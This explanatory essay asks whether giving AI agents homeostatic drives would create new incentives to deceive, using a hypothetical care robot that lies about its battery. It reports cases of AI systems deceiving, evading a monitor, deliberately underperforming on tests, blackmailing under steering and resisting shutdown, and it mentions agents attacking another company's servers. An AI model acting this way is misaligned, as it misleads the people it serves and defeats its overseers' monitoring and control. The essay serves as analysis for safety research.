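# Would giving AI agents homeostatic drives create new incentives to deceive?

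## What a homeostatic drive is, and what would count as a new incentive to deceive

A homeostatic drive is a motive that makes an agent act to keep some internal quantity, such as body temperature or battery charge, near a target level. Animals have such drives, and some researchers want to build them into robots and other AI agents. Suppose a care robot works in an elderly man's flat. Its battery is at 40 per cent, enough for about two more hours. The man wants help with his dinner and asks whether the robot can wait an hour before charging. The true answer is yes. A robot whose only aim is to look after him has no reason to say otherwise, but one that also has a drive to keep its battery full might do better, by its own measure, if it said no and he let it go to charge. Whether drives create such gains depends a good deal on how we define a drive and deception.

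### Setpoints, deviations and drives

The idea of a homeostatic drive comes from physiology. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, defines homeostasis as a self-regulating process by which biological systems stay stable while adjusting to changing external conditions. The French physiologist Claude Bernard argued in the nineteenth century that a stable internal environment is necessary for independent life. The American Walter Cannon later coined the word, choosing the Greek for "similar" over "same" because a body keeps its internal conditions within a range, not at one fixed value. It does this largely through negative feedback, sensing a departure from the target and acting against it.

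When a household thermostat is set to 20 degrees, that temperature is its setpoint. If the room cools to 17, the deviation is 3 degrees, and the thermostat runs the heating until the deviation is gone. A hungry rat has setpoints too, but no single action always restores them, because a way of finding food that works in one place can fail in another. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, argue that older feedback models could supply the command "go eat" but not a strategy for carrying it out in an uncertain world. Their model combines homeostasis with learning. The rat's drive grows with its distance from the setpoint, outcomes that reduce the drive are rewarding, and the rat learns to repeat whatever led to them.

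At the setpoint the drive vanishes. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note that a portion of food that rewards a hungry animal counts as a punishment for a full one, since it pushes the internal state past its optimum. This is satiation: the agent has what it needs, and more of the resource brings no further reward. It sets a homeostatic drive apart from an appetite for as much as possible. (Usage varies. Yoshida and colleagues call the deviation itself the "need", while the survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) uses "drive" for the bare difference between current value and setpoint.)

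For the care robot, the setpoint is a full battery, the deviation is 60 percentage points, and the drive is the motive to close that gap. The thermostat can only switch the heating, so it cannot deceive anyone. The robot can go to its charger, ask to go, wait, or tell the man something false so that he sends it there. Nothing in the definition of a drive favours the honest options over the dishonest one.

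Machines with something like a drive date back to at least the 1940s. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had built and tested his "homeostat" by 16 March 1948, according to the British Library (2016). Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, describes four connected units that, after a disturbance, tried random feedback settings until they returned to equilibrium. By the end of 1949, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter was showing the press robot "tortoises" that would, in theory, recharge themselves. With a fresh battery they steered away from the lamp in their hutch, and as the battery ran down, their amplifiers weakened and they drove up to it. A BBC newsreel reported that this worked, but Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, found no record of the full cycle ever succeeding completely, and Walter thought that most of the machines, left alone, would run out of power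 on the way.

Today the usual way to train an agent with a drive is reinforcement learning. In the scheme that *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* describes, the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and then receives the next observation and a numerical reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Usually the designer decides what earns reward, such as a point for every meal served. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward is the reduction in the agent's own drive.

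A language-model agent has no battery, and its usual training does not reward it for keeping an internal quantity near a setpoint. It consists of a language model and the software around it. The model is a network that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text, and has then been trained further to act as an assistant. The software gives the model instructions and the results of its earlier actions, and carries out the commands the model writes, such as to send an email or run a program.

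### What counts as deception

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a survey with the same main title, borrow a more detailed test from the theory of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and the sender gains or stands to gain from the action. The test does not depend on the sender's intentions, so it can be applied to agents too simple to have any.

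This test requires knowing what an agent believes and what benefits it, which is hard to determine for a language model but easier for an agent with a drive. The robot's reading of its own battery can stand in for its belief, and the fall in its drive is the benefit. All three conditions hold if the gauge reads 40 per cent, the robot answers that it cannot wait, and the man sends it to the charger.

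If the robot says "I cannot wait" because its broken gauge reads 5 per cent, it is mistaken rather than deceptive. Chen and colleagues offer some signs of deception: the signal becomes more likely as its value to the sender rises, it recurs in similar situations, and it influences the receiver. An experimenter could therefore vary how far the robot is from its set point and check whether false answers become more common. This would require some care, because a lower battery also makes "I cannot wait" true more often.

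Some researchers prefer a stricter definition of deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind adapt a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators whatever the insect does. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs to give an opponent a false belief. They reserve "strategic deception" for cases like the poker player's, and suggest testing the dog by seeing whether it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doubts it.

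A small simulated agent with a drive will probably not deceive in a more sophisticated way than a dog does. Experiments with such an agent can still answer a question about incentives, since a dog also gains something by misleading its owner. They can't show that a drive would make a capable system plan against the people who oversee it.

### The same agent with and without the drive

Agents without any needs already have reasons to stay in operation. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. Self-preservation, meaning action to avoid destruction or shutdown, can be either. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that fetches coffee and resists being switched off before the coffee arrives. The paper also gives a test for what an agent intends. Alice intends her plants to grow when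 she waters them, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Similarly, the robot would have no reason to resist if the coffee were certain to arrive whether or not the robot stayed on, so its self-preservation is purely instrumental.

The same test separates two care robots with identical batteries. The first has only its task, and charge matters to it because it can't serve dinners with a flat battery. If another robot permanently took over all its work, it would have no reason to seek the charger. The second also has a drive to stay charged, so it would still seek the charger in that case, because charge is one of its final goals.

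A drive creates a new incentive to deceive if it gives the agent something to gain from deceiving that it would not have with its task alone. Testing for a new incentive requires comparing the same agent on the same task with and without the drive. Finding that an agent with a drive lies or resists shutdown is not enough, because the task alone could give it a reason to do so.

Suppose an hour of helping with dinner is worth 10 to the robot, leaving to charge is worth nothing to its task, and the man will release it only if he believes it cannot wait. Without a drive, the robot loses 10 by lying. If a drive makes charging an hour sooner worth *w*, the gain from lying becomes *w* − 10. The robot still loses 6 by lying if *w* is 4, but it gains 5 if *w* is 15, so only the stronger drive creates a new incentive to deceive. Even then, if the man would also release a robot that said "I can wait,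 but I would rather charge now", the robot would gain just as much by being honest, and lying would add nothing. The incentive therefore depends on how much weight the designer gives the drive against the task, and on whether an honest request would succeed.

The robots with and without the drive must have the same battery. At 5 per cent, the task gives even the robot without a drive good reason to reach its charger, and some reason to exaggerate if the man tends to refuse. If an experimenter removed the battery along with the drive, they could not tell which change mattered.

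The drive can also make a lie less attractive. Suppose the staff of a care home want every robot on its charger once its battery falls below 30 per cent, and the robots earn reward for each meal they serve. A robot at 25 per cent that has no drive to recharge gains by reporting 35, because it can then keep serving meals. A drive to recharge would weaken that incentive, because the robot would also gain from going to its charger.

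Plenty of systems that have no needs deceive. Park and colleagues discuss CICERO, the program that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Chen and colleagues list programs that bluff at poker, language models that underperform on tests on purpose, and AlphaStar, which played the strategy game *StarCraft II* and showed opponents false troop positions while hiding its real attacks. A less playful case, which Smith and colleagues take from work by Farquhar and colleagues, is a model that learned by reinforcement to summarise loan applications. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model took to describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. (Smith and colleagues are unsure whether it planned this or merely acquired a reflex.)

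None of these systems had a level of anything to maintain, so they are a baseline, not evidence against drives. An agent with a drive would have to deceive more than an otherwise identical agent without one before we could attribute the difference to the drive.

An agent with an incentive to deceive will not necessarily do so. In Chen and colleagues' account, deceptive behaviour requires an incentive, the capability to carry it out and a situation that triggers it. A robot that can only drive forwards and turn may have a strong incentive to mislead but no means of doing so. Finding no deception in that robot would therefore be weak evidence about what the same drive would do in a machine that can talk.

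### Built-in needs, described needs and induced states

Studies use the word "need", or the language of emotion, for three different things, and the gain from deceiving differs between them.

A built-in need is an internal quantity that is part of the agent's training objective or actually limits what it can do. The care robot's battery level is one. So are the internal states of the simulated agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). These agents sense their own states and earn reward in proportion to how much their drive falls from one step to the next. If a misleading signal moved such an agent closer to its setpoint, training would reinforce sending it. That would be a new incentive in the full sense if the agent would have gained nothing from the signal without the drive.

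A described need exists only in the text that a language model receives, such as "your energy is 5, and at 0 you shut down". No reward depends on the number, and the model runs as well at 0 as at 100. The sentence may still change what the model does. A researcher can measure the change by running the same prompt with and without the sentence, but interpreting it is harder. Smith and colleagues find it unclear whether a model in a fictional scenario that encourages deceit is trying to mislead anyone or is playing a deceptive character. They add that a prompt can alter what a model believes, so an apparent lie may be honest given those beliefs. If the prompt sets a model's energy at 5 and the model then reports that it is nearly exhausted, it is arguably just repeating what it has read.

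An induced state is a distress-like internal state that researchers produce by changing a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. They usually do this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to those activations. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) cites experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Intervening on the model's internal representations of emotion concepts changed how often it blackmailed, flattered and exploited loopholes in how its reward was scored. Zare accepts that these representations affect behaviour, but argues that for an agent to have emotions of its own, it would also need "regulatory embodiment", a body-like regulation that gives it something at stake.

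Steering lacks the feedback loop of a drive. Eating makes a rat less hungry, but lying doesn't reduce the steering applied to a model, so the model gains no relief from it. If a steered model lies more often, the steering has changed its dispositions, which is worrying but different from creating a new incentive to deceive.

Proposals for machines with homeostatic drives concern built-in needs. Sarosiek (2024), in *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence*, for instance, envisages systems that would treat outside events as disturbances of an internal equilibrium and choose their actions partly to keep their own operation stable. Most experiments on language models instead test needs described in a prompt or states induced by steering, because neither requires training a new model. The evidence on built-in needs comes largely from much simpler agents,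 many of which have few ways to mislead anyone.

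## How homeostatic reinforcement learning turns a need into a reward

Many of these simpler agents learn by homeostatic reinforcement learning. Most versions of it derive from two formulas by Keramati and Gutkin, one for the drive and one for the reward. These formulas determine how much an agent gains from getting what it needs, honestly or not.

### From internal state to reward

The internal state is a list of the levels of the quantities a body has to regulate, such as glucose, water and temperature. Keramati and Gutkin treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per quantity. The setpoint is another point in that space, and outcomes move the agent's internal state through it. A salty soup, for instance, moves an animal's state along both the salt and water dimensions.

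The drive, *D*, measures how far the current state lies from the setpoint:

D = ( |s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

h₁ is the current level of the first quantity and s₁ is its setpoint, h₂ and s₂ are the level and setpoint of the second, and the sum runs over every regulated quantity. The vertical bars mean only the size of a gap counts, so 2 degrees too hot is as bad as 2 degrees too cold. The modeller chooses the exponents n and m. If both are 2, *D* is the straight-line distance between the current levels and their setpoints.

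The reward, *r*, for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Keramati and Gutkin want n to be larger than m, and m to be larger than 1. Setting n to 4 and m to 2 meets both conditions, and with a single need it makes *D* the square of the deviation. Suppose the care robot's setpoint is a charge of 80 per cent instead of a full battery, so that it can overshoot. A recharge of 10 units then has these values:

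| Charge before | Charge after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 2,500 | 1,600 | 900 |
| 70 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 75 | 85 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 80 | 90 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The same 10 units are worth nine times as much at a deviation of 50 as at a deviation of 10, and at the setpoint they bring a reward of −100. A robot that earned a point for every unit of charge would have no reason to leave the charger, but this one becomes satiated and loses reward by charging past 80 per cent. From 70 per cent, a recharge of 20 units is worth nothing and one of 30 units loses 300. Keramati and Gutkin offer this rise and fall in value as a test of their model, since earlier models multiplied the size of a meal by the animal's hunger, which makes a meal's value rise in a straight line with its size.

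The stronger pull under deprivation comes from having n larger than m. With straight-line distance and a single need, 10 units would be worth 10 to a robot at 30 per cent and 10 to a robot at 70. It also changes the earlier example of the man's dinner, in which charging an hour sooner was worth a fixed amount *w*. Under a squared drive, *w* grows as the battery runs down, so a lie that doesn't pay at 70 per cent might pay at 30. (The units are arbitrary. A designer still has to decide how many points of drive reduction equal one dinner served.)

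When m is larger than 1, needs compete. If the robot is also 50 units away from its ideal temperature, the first recharge in the table is worth about 567 instead of 900, because charging removes a smaller share of its total need. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in animals, where hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a calcium shortage reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

### Why seeking reward keeps the agent stable

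Let *g* be the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which a learning agent multiplies a future reward once for every step of delay. If the drive starts at D₀ and then takes the values D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, the total reward that the agent tries to maximise is:

(D₀ − D₁) + g(D₁ − D₂) + g²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after the first appears twice. The sum subtracts D₁ in full and then adds it back multiplied by *g*, which leaves −(1 − g)D₁. The same happens to D₂ one step later, with an extra factor of *g*. Collecting the terms gives:

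total reward = D₀ − (1 − g)(D₁ + gD₂ + g²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change its starting drive, D₀. Since 1 − g is positive, it can raise the total only by lowering the discounted sum of later drives. Maximising reward is therefore the same task as minimising deviation. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint, where the last drive is zero and leaves no extra term in the sum.

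If *g* equals 1, the factor 1 − g is zero and the later drives drop out. A robot at 30 per cent that can charge to 80 in a single step earns 2,500 if it charges at once. If it first idles at 30 per cent for ten steps and *g* is 0.9, it earns only about 872. Without discounting, it earns 2,500 in both cases, so its reward gives it no reason to hurry. When the robot will be charged eventually anyway, its drive therefore gives it a reason to lie to avoid waiting only if it discounts the future.

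*eLife* published the referees' reports alongside Keramati and Gutkin's paper. One referee objected that the proof assumes its conclusion, because they define reward as movement towards the setpoint and then show that seeking reward leads there. The objection is fair for animals, because the proof can't establish that rats' rewards really have this form. It matters less for a machine, because the designer can build in this kind of reward, and the equivalence between seeking reward and moving towards the setpoint then follows.

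The referee also disputed the claim that stability explains why animals discount at all. Without discounting, the model would assign no net punishment to a fever of 45°C followed by a recovery. But no animal recovers from 45°C, so the referee thought discounting solved a problem that existed only in the formalism, and that animals more likely discount because the future is unpredictable. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation, and added a simulation of how a naive agent might avoid lethal states without ever visiting them. The agent started 30 units from its setpoint and moved one unit at a time. Over a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units away, because long runs of steps in one direction are improbable and every step outwards brings a small punishment that discourages the next. This protection depends on the steps being small, and a robot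 at the top of a staircase gets no series of small punishments before it falls.

### What the model explains in animals

Older theories of drive had trouble explaining why animals eat, drink or shiver before they have a deficit. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which rats received a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, every day. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agent, which could either start a warming response or do nothing, learned the same habit because warming up early reduced its total deviation from its target temperature.

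In an earlier paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, Keramati and Gutkin calculated how much an animal should shiver when it expects the cold. If *g* is close to 1, it should warm itself by half the expected drop. An animal that expects to lose 2 degrees should first warm itself by 1. It then spends a while 1 degree too hot and an equal time 1 degree too cold, which a squared drive counts as half as bad as spending that second period 2 degrees too cold. An agent's drive can therefore move it to act even at its setpoint, if it has learned that a shortage is coming. A care robot, for example, might ask for its charger well before its battery is low.

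The model also makes the agent risk-averse. At a deviation of 50, a guaranteed recharge of 10 units is worth 900, while an even chance of 20 units or nothing is worth 800 on average. In a simulation with two compartments that supplied the same energy on average, the agent came to prefer the one with the steadier supply. The 2011 paper warns against extending this to money or social rewards, which have no obvious setpoint.

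The closest comparison with data concerns salt. Rats that lack sodium drink strong salt solutions they would otherwise avoid. They largely ignore potassium chloride. They drink lithium chloride as readily as sodium chloride, even though it does nothing for their shortage, probably because it excites the same taste fibres. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) simulates rats with one need, body sodium. The simulated rats compute their reward when they taste a solution, based on how much sodium the taste leads them to expect, and they correct that expectation as their sodium level changes.

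Duriez and colleagues tuned the simulated rats until potassium made up about a tenth of what they drank, as in a ten-minute test with real rats. They then compared the simulated learning signal, the gap between the reward received and the reward expected, with measured dopamine release. Many neuroscientists think dopamine, a chemical messenger, carries this signal in the brain. Both the simulated signal and dopamine release fell between the first five doses of sodium and the last five. The differences between simulation and experiment were not statistically significant, but the dopamine data came from only five rats, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference. The simulated rats also drank lithium and sodium about equally, but this is weaker support for the model than it seems, because the model starts with the same expected value for both salts. Offered lithium alone, the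 simulated rats drank it at first and stopped once their estimate of its value had fallen nearly to zero, a prediction that experimenters could test.

Later experiments partly support the theory. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, stimulated neurons that promote hunger and found stronger dopamine responses to cues for food but not to cues for water. This fits a reward that rises only for what the animal lacks. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, fed salt solution to sodium-depleted rats and found that, in those that reached satiation, dopamine release fell sharply just before their appetite did. That order fits the theory, but the sharp fall fits less well, because under a squared drive each dose should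 be worth only a little less than the one before.

Overeating is harder for the theory to explain, as the journal's editors pointed out. Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus to the reward for very tasty food, whatever the animal's state. With a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint. If the care robot earned an extra 100 points for every 10-unit recharge, it would behave as though its setpoint were 85 per cent instead of 80. The bonus is an ad hoc addition, since the original formula doesn't produce overeating by itself, but it shows designers that an agent will stop when it has enough only if nothing else rewards it for carrying on.

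A false estimate can also mislead the agent about its own needs. Rats like saccharin, although it contains no calories. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that its taste leads rats to overestimate how well it will meet their needs. They note that seeking reward keeps an animal's internal state stable only if its estimates are right on average. A robot with a faulty battery gauge would likewise pursue a good reading, even if its battery stayed low.

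### Drifting bodies, neural networks and rival needs

In the 2014 model, the internal state changes only when the agent does something. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent could reach its setpoint once and never act again. They gave their agent a body that drifts away from the setpoint on its own and tires from both exertion and lack of sleep. They also replaced separate time steps with continuous time and showed that maximising reward still amounts to minimising deviation from the setpoint. Their simulated agent explored a walled area with a fixed source for each resource. After training, it predicted less future discomfort near the resource it was short of, which showed that it had learned where to go. Laurencon and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, but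 the drift is essential for thinking about robots, because a robot's battery drains all the time and its need for charge returns after every recharge.

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, has extended the model to agents that must also learn to move. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, a simulated four-legged animal controlled eight joints and was surrounded by red and blue food balls that supplied two different nutrients. Its reward was the fall in the squared distance from its setpoint, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture. It learned to walk to the food it needed.

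The researchers then offered the animal diets with a fixed mix of the two nutrients, so that it could not get enough of one without too much of the other. Biologists have seen locusts settle this conflict in three ways: by staying as close as they can to the ideal intake of both, by letting the surplus of one equal the shortage of the other, or by regulating one and ignoring the other. The simulated animals showed all three patterns, depending on how their bodies processed the nutrients. The researchers could also push an animal from the first pattern towards the third by giving the blue nutrient up to sixteen times the weight of the red in the drive. The designer's weights therefore decided which shortage the animal would tolerate. (This version of the drive adds up the squared deviations, which amounts to setting m to 1. A shortage of one nutrient then leaves the reward for the other unchanged,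 and the competition comes from the diet alone.)

An agent can handle several needs without combining them into a single drive. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues describe work by Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over the next action. This made the agents more efficient in complex environments. The review also describes detours, in which an agent lets one quantity get worse for a time because this reduces the total deviation later. In a fever, for example, the body lets its temperature rise above normal while it fights an infection. An observer who saw only the start of a detour could easily misjudge what the agent was trying to regulate.

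Yoshida and colleagues hope to extend the model beyond hunger and thirst. They cite proposals to treat people's financial goals as setpoints, to explain some symptoms of depression as a distorted drive, and to account for cocaine addiction. They also report that the method has worked on a physical robot. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) takes homeostatic reward as a design principle for AI systems, which would monitor internal quantities such as their own energy. It contrasts this with rewards for curiosity, which depend on external signals. Such a system would first need a defined internal environment. A rat is born with one, but someone would have to specify what counts as hunger for a piece of software.

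### What the formula leaves out

Every quantity in the reward formula concerns the agent's own body, and none measures truthfulness. The care robot therefore gets a reward of 900 for going from 30 to 40 per cent, whether the man believed its lie or granted its honest request.

The formula also has no term for anyone else's needs. Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that have an underlying regulatory system, and describe social rewards as a challenge for later work. The man's hunger affects the robot's reward only if a designer adds it to the formula, as some designers of coupled agents have done.

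Homeostatic reinforcement learning also sets no fixed value on being switched off. The 2014 proof compares only paths that reach the setpoint, so it does not cover a path that someone cuts short at 30 per cent. When a nutrient level in the simulated four-legged animal strayed too far, the animal "died", which meant only that the episode ended and the rewards and punishments stopped. Whether an agent would gain by avoiding such an ending depends on the rewards it would otherwise have collected and on any penalty the designer attaches to the ending.

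## Who wants to give machines needs or emotions, and who objects

Keramati and Gutkin built their model to explain animal behavior. Researchers who want to put drives into machines hope that a machine with a stake in its own condition will cope better with surprises, and some also hope that it will treat people better. Critics reply that such a machine would be harder to control than one without a stake, or that it might suffer.

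### Vulnerable robots that regulate themselves

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) argues that an agent in an unpredictable world should have a goal of its own, self-preservation. The paper proposes using soft robotics, a field whose researchers have developed electronic skins that detect damage and circuits that repair themselves. A robot with such a body could sense a cut and treat it as bad for itself. Man and Damasio expect that regulating its own condition in this way would give the robot motivation and a way to evaluate its behaviour, much as feelings do in animals.

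Man and Damasio list three benefits of building robots with a drive for self-preservation: the robots would have equivalents of feelings, they would work better across a range of environments, and researchers could use them to study consciousness and intelligence. None of these benefits concerns how the robots would treat people. They suggest that a feeling robot need not be dangerous, provided it also has empathy, with a fixed link between its own feelings and those of others. This is a form of empathic coupling, a design in which another agent's deviation from its set point counts as part of one's own drive. Good conduct would therefore come from the link, which a designer would have to add to the drive for self-preservation.

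More recently, Galus (2026) proposed a design with a similar body-like layer but a different purpose. *From Biological Precursors to Artificial Cognition* examines when people could rationally attribute consciousness to a machine. Its proposed architecture, the Motivated Emotional Mind, would add emotion and interoception (sensing one's own internal condition) to a machine's perception and memory. Galus presents it as a research programme that still needs empirical validation and calls for ethical caution.

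### Empowerment and four routes to alignment

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, make the most detailed case that needs would make machines safer in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They want agents that can break down and die. In most simulations an agent that "dies" starts again, as the four-legged animal in the nutrition study did, but the agents they propose would not. Their bodies would also deteriorate. For example, a camera might lose resolution as energy runs low, or a motor might weaken with use.

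Such an agent needs to stay out of states from which no action can rescue it. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that over long periods the best way to do this is to maximise empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future. The usual formula is:

E = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state of the world afterwards. I is the mutual information between them, the number of bits that knowing the action tells you about the later state. The agent's empowerment is the largest value that I can take over all the ways of choosing actions. If chance plays no part, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A care robot that can get to any of eight places in the flat within a minute has an empowerment of 3 bits. If the man shuts a door and leaves it only four, it has 2 bits. With a flat battery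 it can only stay where it is, and its empowerment is zero. (Christov-Moore and colleagues add a second term for how accurately the agent can predict the results of its actions.)

They describe the underlying drive as homeostatic, but empowerment has no setpoint. A robot built to keep its battery at 80 per cent stops seeking charge at that level, but one built to increase its options gains from each additional place it can go. The safety that might come from an agent having enough therefore doesn't apply to this part of the proposal.

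Christov-Moore and colleagues claim four routes from vulnerability to alignment, by which they mean that the agents would have a robust regard for the well-being of others. One is caution. You can easily put the lid back on a glass jar, but you can't easily mend a smashed one. An agent that has learned from such losses should become wary of drastic acts in general, including gambles with a high reward. The difficulty is whose losses count. Christov-Moore and colleagues define a point of no return relative to the agent. If the man falls and breaks his hip, the harm may be permanent for him and leave all of the robot's options open, whereas a permanent shutdown closes every option the robot has. (They acknowledge that such an agent might resist shutdown.)

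Self-interest can also widen to include others. People and other agents can expand or limit the robot's future options, so it often benefits from keeping them able to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues go further and argue that a vulnerable agent has no fixed border between itself and the world. Its model of itself may come to include whatever it can predict and coordinate with, and it would then try to empower that as well. They cite a simulation of an agent and its pet, in which the agent was built to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. The agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move about more, although it had no explicit goal of helping. But it did this when its representation of the world included the pet's states, and the designer chooses whether to include them.

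This route also depends on the robot needing the person. A care robot has less reason to keep the man well if it can charge and repair itself than if it relies on him to plug it in. The argument doesn't require the man to be well informed, either. If he reliably believes what the robot tells him, it can predict and coordinate with him even when what it says is false.

In the third route, agents share signals of stress, so one agent's distress disturbs another's equilibrium and gives it a motive of its own to help. This is empathic coupling again. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents that only observed a partner's need did not help. That result counts against the broader claim in their title, that the conditions of embodiment enable care, because shared vulnerability was not enough to produce help in that experiment.

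The last route is to give the agent a stake in the world. An agent with a body depends on its surroundings, so it has a reason to look after them. How much this helps people depends on how much its needs overlap with theirs. A robot, for example, needs electricity and spare parts but not clean drinking water.

Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiments of their own. All four routes are based on the idea that people will find machines easier to understand, and perhaps to trust, if the machines also face damage and death. Without that shared experience, they argue, a capable machine's motives may be fundamentally alien. Responding to a similar worry, Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that alien motives need not be unsafe, as long as the AI follows instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, a care robot could be safe around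 the man without sharing any of his vulnerabilities.

### Internal regulation as an engineering tool

Candia-Rivera, in the *Interoceptive machine framework*, makes no claim that machines would feel anything. The aim is stability. The machine would track internal quantities such as energy, heat, strain on its motors and its own uncertainty, each with a preferred range, and would lose reward when they left it:

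reward = task reward − λ × homeostatic cost

The penalty rises as the quantities leave their ranges, and λ sets its weight relative to the task. Subtracting the penalty doesn't by itself prevent success at the task from making up for severe internal instability, though Candia-Rivera suggests it may. If λ is 1 and a job adds 60 points but overheats the motors for a penalty of 50, the robot still gains 10 points. The full design handles this separately, with a layer that puts stability ahead of all the machine's other goals.

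Another part predicts threats to the machine's condition, as a kind of "gut feeling", and makes it more careful before anything has gone wrong. A further part prompts it to gather information, but more cautiously when the predicted harm to its condition is high. Candia-Rivera has assistive uses in mind, such as a device for people with dementia that avoids persistent or stressful interactions. The listed failure modes include excessive avoidance and handing over too many decisions.

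Candia-Rivera proposes to test the design by removing its parts one at a time and in pairs. The complete machine should take fewer unsafe actions, recover faster from disturbances and hold back more often when it is unsure. These are useful tests of robustness, but none measures honesty. One proposed safeguard is relevant to honesty because the machine would show its users how uncertain it is and what its limits are. If the care robot also displayed its battery level, the man could see for himself whether it could wait an hour.

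### A few basic wants in control of a larger system

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador sees drives as a way to control AI. In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), he argues that a small set of wants keeps durable control over a much larger cognitive system in biological brains, and that AI safety should learn from this. The essay starts from a July 2026 incident in which roughly 700 AI agents at OpenAI joined an unprompted attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Zador thinks the agents knew they were breaking the rules but did not care.

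Zador defines "knowing" and "caring" by what can be observed. An agent knows that something is harmful if the harm registers anywhere in its internal workings, and it cares if this changes its behaviour. Developers now train language models mostly on text, then add a final round that rewards helpful, harmless behaviour. The caption to the essay's illustration calls this a "veneer" that can easily come off. Hunger is harder to remove, because a person can learn a great deal about nutrition, or decide to fast for a week, and still be hungry.

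The comparison supports the claim that a want can last, but it doesn't show what a machine should want. A machine with a lasting want for slightly the wrong thing would keep pursuing it for a long time, like the rats that go on drinking saccharin. A fixed rule that blocked harmful commands would also satisfy Zador's definition of caring, because it would change what the agent did, though it might be easier to get around than a drive.

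Zador's contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) points to social instincts as a source of wants, and suggests they could inspire ways to align AI. Social species cooperate, share and sometimes act selflessly, and people have harnessed those instincts through domestication. A sheepdog is a better precedent for this than a hungry rat, because people have bred it largely to want to work with them.

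*Artificial Id* (2026) proposes a similar division, in which an "id" supplies the drive that determines what the agent keeps pursuing and a separate "ego" does the reasoning. The drive need not contain an explicit goal, since it can make some behaviours more persistent than others without one. The agent will stay aligned only if the signals that feed the drive correspond to outcomes that benefit the user. The accompanying experiment did not test the complete system or its safeguards, so it is unclear whether that correspondence would last.

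### Drives aimed at other people

Two of the best-known researchers in AI would also build in drives, but not for the machine's own benefit. Geoffrey Hinton proposed in August 2025 that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. A mother and her baby were, Hinton said, the only case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Yann LeCun replied that this resembled a proposal of LeCun's own, to build systems that can act only to fulfil the objectives people give them, within hardwired guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy. (In 2019 LeCun and Zador had argued together that machines need not have the survival instinct that evolution gave animals.)

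Unlike Man and Damasio's robot, whose drives track its own condition, a care robot with a maternal drive would track the man's bodily condition. Its drive would grow when he was hungry and vanish when he had eaten. It would have no reason to exaggerate its need to charge unless it expected to look after him better on a full battery.

The robot might still gain from other lies. If the man refuses his dinner, it could falsely tell him that his daughter is coming to eat with him. If he then eats, the robot's drive falls and all the conditions for deception hold, even though the lie was for his own good. A drive aimed at others removes one kind of incentive to deceive but can create another, which is presumably why LeCun would combine empathy with submission to humans. A robot that had to respect the man's refusal would gain less from deceiving him.

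### Machines that do not maintain themselves

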